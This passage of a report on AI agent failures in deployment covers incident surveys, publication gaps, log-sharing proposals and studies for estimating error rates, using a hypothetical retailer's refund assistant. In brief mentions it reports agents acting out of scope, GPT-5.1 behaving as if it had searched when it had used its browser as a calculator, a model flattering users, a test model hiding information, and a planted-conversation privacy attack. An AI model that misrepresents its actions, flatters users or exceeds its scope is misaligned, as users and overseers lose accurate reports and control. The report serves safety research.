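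A fast response depends on deciding in advance who may switch the assistant off, including at weekends. In the survey that Mascellino describes, 32.2% of respondents said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Reversing the damage may be harder. According to Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), only 30% of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to reverse harmful actions by agents.

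### How often incidents happen

Rao and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and workshop participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The retailer's 90 wrong refusals would probably never appear in such a database. Yet some entries involve no harm, such as OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* (2026), which records a security company's warning about agents as a "hazard". Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but as with the self-driving cars, calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how much the agents were used.

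Surveys include companies whose incidents never made the news, but the sponsors usually sell something related to the problem. EY (2026), which sells business advice, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey leaders. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey paid for by IBM, which sells AI and consulting. The AI software company Dataiku commissioned the survey in The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), and DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers research by the software company Gravitee.

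| Reported by | Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | 99% had an agent problem or near miss that needed action in the past year |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | 804 decision-makers, all at large organisations using agents | 98% had had a disruptive incident involving an agent |
| Nordqvist | IBM | 3,221 executives at large organisations | 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or senior leaders in the past year |
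| Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | 65% had seen agents act out of scope, and 29% reported measurable impact |
| DIGIT | Gravitee | Firms | About half reported an agent security incident |
| The News International | Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | 31% had seen an agent break policy in a way that affected the business or customers |

The results range from 31% to 99% partly because the surveys count different things. EY's figure includes near misses, while Dataiku's includes only incidents that affected the business or its customers. Companies that monitor their agents closely may also report more incidents because they notice more of them.

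A survey that asks only whether a company has had an incident cannot measure a failure rate, even if it defines "incident" clearly and companies answer honestly. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 causes a serious incident at every company. A company with 1,000 conversations a month has an 11% chance of at least one incident in a year. The retailer, with 10,000 a month, has a 70% chance, and a company with 100,000 a month is almost certain to have one. The company with the most conversations would look the most dangerous, although all three applications have the same incident rate per conversation.

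The surveys suggest that agent incidents are common at large organisations, but the retailer cannot use them to predict its own error rate. It can estimate that rate from random samples of its conversations, because it knows how many it reviewed and how many went wrong.

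## Where research falls short of what organisations need

The retailer can measure its own assistant's error rate, but it will find little published evidence on how similar applications perform in live use or which safeguards work best there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this gap by counting what leading AI companies and universities publish.

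### What leading institutions study

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

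To find papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "privacy", "bias" and "evaluation". This roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI model then rejected about two thirds of what remained, leaving 1,178 papers. A model sorted these into eight categories. The companies' papers were mostly about testing models and about alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work dealt with models before release.

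In a separate keyword search, the researchers looked for high-stakes topics in all the generative AI papers. They divided each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so the adjusted totals are smaller. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) dealt with at least one of the topics.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that were safety papers |
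|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. Most generative AI papers are on other topics, such as making models more capable. The last column of the table implies that roughly 110 of the matching papers were safety papers, or about one in six of all the safety papers.

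The keyword search is also crude. It would count a paper on predicting share prices if the abstract contained the word "financial", but could miss one on prompt injection in a customer-service agent, so the true share could be higher or lower. Two narrower findings matter more to a deployer. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, and Strauss and colleagues knew of little or no published research on how well companies that build on other firms' models use guardrails.

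The eleven institutions do not include Bloomberg or GovTech, which have both published tests based on their own risk lists. The data end before much of the recent work on agents. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), covers the same period.

### A newer count

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It classes 2,182 of them as safety research. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system, while almost 94% relied on automated measurements.

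These figures do not show that deployment research has declined since the earlier study, because Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly. They place most reliability research in another category and discrimination research under ethics, where 4.8% of papers drew on deployed systems. They also used language models to classify titles and abstracts. When a second model repeated the selection of papers, its chance-corrected agreement with the first was a moderate 0.46.

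Silva and Oduro, who mainly studied how AI research treats racism against Black people, found no safety paper that named Black communities in its abstract. Several papers did find that filters for toxic text or hate speech harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. A retailer that searched only the safety literature before buying a filter could miss this evidence, even though unequal treatment is on its list of risks.

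### Why companies publish so little

The most useful evidence is in private logs. Rao and colleagues report that the law may forbid sharing personal data in logs without consent, and that suppliers' privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Even with the logs, the developer sees only part of what happens. It may receive the text of a refund conversation without knowing whether the grinder was cracked or whether staff later reversed the refusal.

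Companies also have reasons not to disclose failures. A log that shows bias or a privacy leak could help someone sue, and a retailer that publishes a 2% error rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Developers worry about revealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on private disclosure.

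Even with the logs, researchers need people who can recognise a wrong answer. A computer science postgraduate can spot an invented web address, but judging a summary of a bowel examination takes a doctor. Such experts are expensive, and their employers need them for other work.

Many studies of companies rely on talking to staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 87% had academic authors and about 20% had authors from industry. Researchers mostly gathered practitioners' views directly, for example in workshops with an average of 12 people. Researchers can learn from this what staff find difficult, but not how often their applications fail.

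Results tied to one firm are also hard to publish. Suppose the retailer finds that a second check halves its wrong refusals. Journal reviewers cannot rerun the test without the private conversations, and the result may not apply to a bank. They can reasonably prefer a study on a public benchmark, even if the study is less relevant to real applications. Many deployers have no formal benchmark of their own to publish instead.

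### Opening logs to researchers

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies with high-risk applications give outsiders access to event logs, traces of the steps the system took, and records of the model's version, training and known limits. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

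The event logs would use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person's data are included. This works well for measuring common events, such as how often assistants pass cases to staff. But the noise also hides anything that affects only one person, so auditors would need the original records to find a single disclosed address.

Strauss and colleagues expect the technical work to be easy because monitoring tools already record data in similar formats. The legal and commercial obstacles look harder to remove. Researchers with access to developers' logs would also still miss much of what happens in other companies' products. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI but excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and all traffic from applications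 that other companies had built on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, each study used about 250,000 conversations from either Claude's own chat service or its coding agent. The pilot shows that outside groups can choose research questions without reading private chats. But the retailer would learn little about refund errors from conversations in either product.

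Aggregate results can still carry some privacy risk. Testers hired by Anthropic could not identify any users, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that their audit did not consider a malicious researcher who plants conversations in Claude to extract other users' information. This attack might require millions of planted conversations, so it may be impractical for most people.

Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much closer access to its internal tools. Dmytro Sizov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Deployers could copy these terms. A retailer might let a university study its refund decisions and keep the right to remove customers' details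 from the paper, but not an embarrassing error rate.

### Legal protection and shared test sites

Strauss and colleagues also want "safe harbours", laws that protect companies that share data and researchers who test systems in good faith. They compare this to US banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions, shields them from being sued for reports filed in good faith, and punishes misuse of the information.

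A similar law could protect the retailer from a claim that it broke a confidentiality agreement by giving logs to an approved researcher. It should not stop a customer from claiming $80 they were wrongly refused. If sharing a log cancelled the retailer's liability for the errors in it, customers would bear the losses from those errors. Reports under the banking model are also secret, but AI researchers would need permission to publish at least the failure rates and methods.

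A shared test site would avoid most of the privacy problem. Several retailers could contribute policies and difficult cases to one imaginary shop, built like the retailer's own test system. A small retailer could then use cases it could not afford to write. This would help with the lack of suitable test data that participants in Singapore's Assurance Pilot reported.

The test site would need hidden test cases, as the retailer's own tests do, and its members would need to share real failures and how often each kind occurs. Otherwise, companies could compare products under the same conditions but still not know how those products would perform with customers. A test site is probably the easiest remedy to start with, but checking whether it resembles real use would require access to logs.

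### Product safety and catastrophic risk

More research on business applications would need money and skilled people, and some researchers think these should go elsewhere. They worry mainly that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They argue that a company already has a commercial reason to stop its refund assistant from inventing policies, so charities should fund work that no company will pay for. Making current products safer may also increase the danger, because it encourages adoption and brings in money to build more capable systems.

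Their other complaint is that people mistake product safety for work on catastrophic risk. Suppose testers give a model two conflicting instructions and it hides information to satisfy one of them. The testers might report this as an early sign of AI scheming against humans, when it may show only that the model reasoned its way through a badly designed scenario. Fixing that behaviour could improve a product without revealing anything about how to control a far more capable system.

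Companies probably spend more on product safety than some comparisons suggest. The post *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, from the research organisation Apart, contrasts $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the larger figure must include a good deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the author agreed.

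Others reply that deployment exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI had not been tracking this behaviour before it appeared in live use. Sales can also fund safety work on a scale that charities cannot match, and customers soon notice when a monitoring tool doesn't work. Safeguards in the application can stop harms that the model's training did not prevent.

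This argument is strongest for harms that the buyer notices. A retailer will pay for a tool that prevents duplicate refunds, but has less reason to buy one that finds customers it has underpaid. Commercial feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI found when users' ratings contributed to one of its models flattering them.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial pressure and concern about existential risk have together drawn attention away from deployed products. Researchers who worry about catastrophe make nearly the opposite complaint. Silva and Oduro's figures don't clearly support either one. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers they counted (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The largest group, 35%, studied how models work internally, which could help with both catastrophic risks and the safety of deployed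 products. Companies also publish research outside conferences, so the count does not show how they divide their effort.

The two kinds of work overlap most in their methods. People worried about AI-assisted attacks and people worried about leaked addresses both need to estimate how likely a rare failure is, and to have tests that predict how a system will behave in use. The two kinds of work have little in common when the problem is an out-of-date returns policy, or a system capable enough to defeat every human check.

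Companies have an incentive to fix their own products, but much less incentive to tell others how they did it. Public or charitable money would therefore do more good paying for shared evidence than for improvements to one firm's product.

### Do tests before release predict failures afterwards?

A retailer deciding how many customers to include in the first stage of a release needs to know how far to trust a good test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores gave unsafe or ambiguous replies in live use.

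Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic test. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared how often each kind occurred with how often it occurred after release.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the new test was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model gave equally good estimates overall. The worst forecast was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). Most of the largest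 errors seem to have come from differences between the test set-up and the live service.

Twenty deployers could run a similar study without sharing any conversations. Before release, each would give an outside group its predicted rate for every harm on its risk list. After release, its staff would check 1,000 random conversations. For the retailer, this would take 50 hours, cost $1,500 and measure a 2% error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. If most predictions were within a factor of two of the measured rates, later deployers could justify starting with more customers.

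### How can a deployer estimate rare, severe failures?

Confirming that an application discloses at most one address in 20,000 conversations would take more ordinary tests than is practical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply, even if it has not yet produced one. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

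Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes a failure once in a million attempts (10⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it falls by about a third again with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure rate of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
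| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest prompts, so a few unusual ones can distort it. The method also assumes that live prompts resemble the test prompts.

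In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) save effort by concentrating on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their method uses signals from inside the model, which a retailer using a commercial service usually cannot see. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how likely it is, which is also a limitation of red-teaming.

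Researchers could compare such methods on a test assistant with a planted fault that reveals an invented address once in 20,000 conversations. Each method would get 3,000 conversations to estimate the rate. The researchers would know the true rate, so they could easily score the estimates. Real faults may be less regular than the planted one. The results would help the retailer decide whether it can ever rely on tests for this harm, or must always keep addresses away from the model.

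### How can a filter follow a company's own policy?

The retailer may have to choose between a trained classifier, a model that reads its policy, and rules written in code. Existing results don't help much with that choice, because general-purpose filters missed most violations of Bloomberg's financial rules, and many test sets contain a far higher share of violations than real conversations do.

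Ten companies could each supply a policy, a few hundred known violations and 2,000 ordinary replies. That many ordinary replies would be enough to measure a false positive rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Researchers would then change one rule and check whether the filter's decisions changed only where that rule applied. The test data should also include different dialects and languages. A company could use the results to choose the cheapest filter that it can change without retraining.

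### When can a system tell that it is about to fail?

A model's stated confidence is often a weak guide to whether its answer is right. A retailer that uses a model to handle refunds therefore needs to know which other warning signs, such as disagreement between repeated answers, work best for deciding which refunds go to staff.

To compare them, the retailer could record every signal for 5,000 conversations and have staff decide the same cases without seeing the assistant's answers. At three minutes per case, this would cost $7,500 and should reveal about 100 wrong decisions. The best signals would catch the most errors for a given number of cases sent to staff. The researchers should repeat the comparison after a model update to see whether the same signals still work.

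### Which forms of human review catch errors?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use ask people to approve actions as they happen. None used "intent anchoring", in which an LLM takes over the person's judgement, although five recent academic papers studied it. The paper concludes that researchers should work on making human review more effective. That is a useful aim, but the popularity of approval requests does not show that they work, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved a dangerous command.

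A retailer could randomly assign its reviewers to approve or overturn the assistant's decision, choose between two proposed decisions, or decide the case before seeing the assistant's proposal. It would plant known errors in each group's work. About 95 errors per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 70% one, though it would need more if reviewers differed greatly in skill. The study should also count correct decisions that reviewers overturned. The retailer could then decide which method to use and how many reviewers to hire.

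### Do two safeguards miss the same errors?

Before paying for a second check, the retailer needs to know how many of the first check's misses it would catch. Researchers could run pairs of checks on the same 500 wrong decisions. If each check misses 50 and they fail independently, both should miss only about five of the same errors. If they miss 40 of the same errors, the second catches just ten that the first missed, and the money might be better spent on staff. The study should include checks that use the same model, checks that use models from different developers, and checks written in ordinary code.

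### When does one company's result apply to another?

Most deployers are too small to run all these studies, so they need to know which published results they can rely on. Ten firms could test the same safeguard in the same way, for example by adding a claim checker to a random half of their conversations and comparing error rates. They would publish the results with a description of each application, but without customers' data.

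If the checker roughly halved errors at nine of the ten firms, an eleventh could reasonably install it after a small test. If it helped the retailers but not the banks, a bank would know it needed its own trial. Publishing the ten results together would also mean that no firm had to be the only one to admit its errors.
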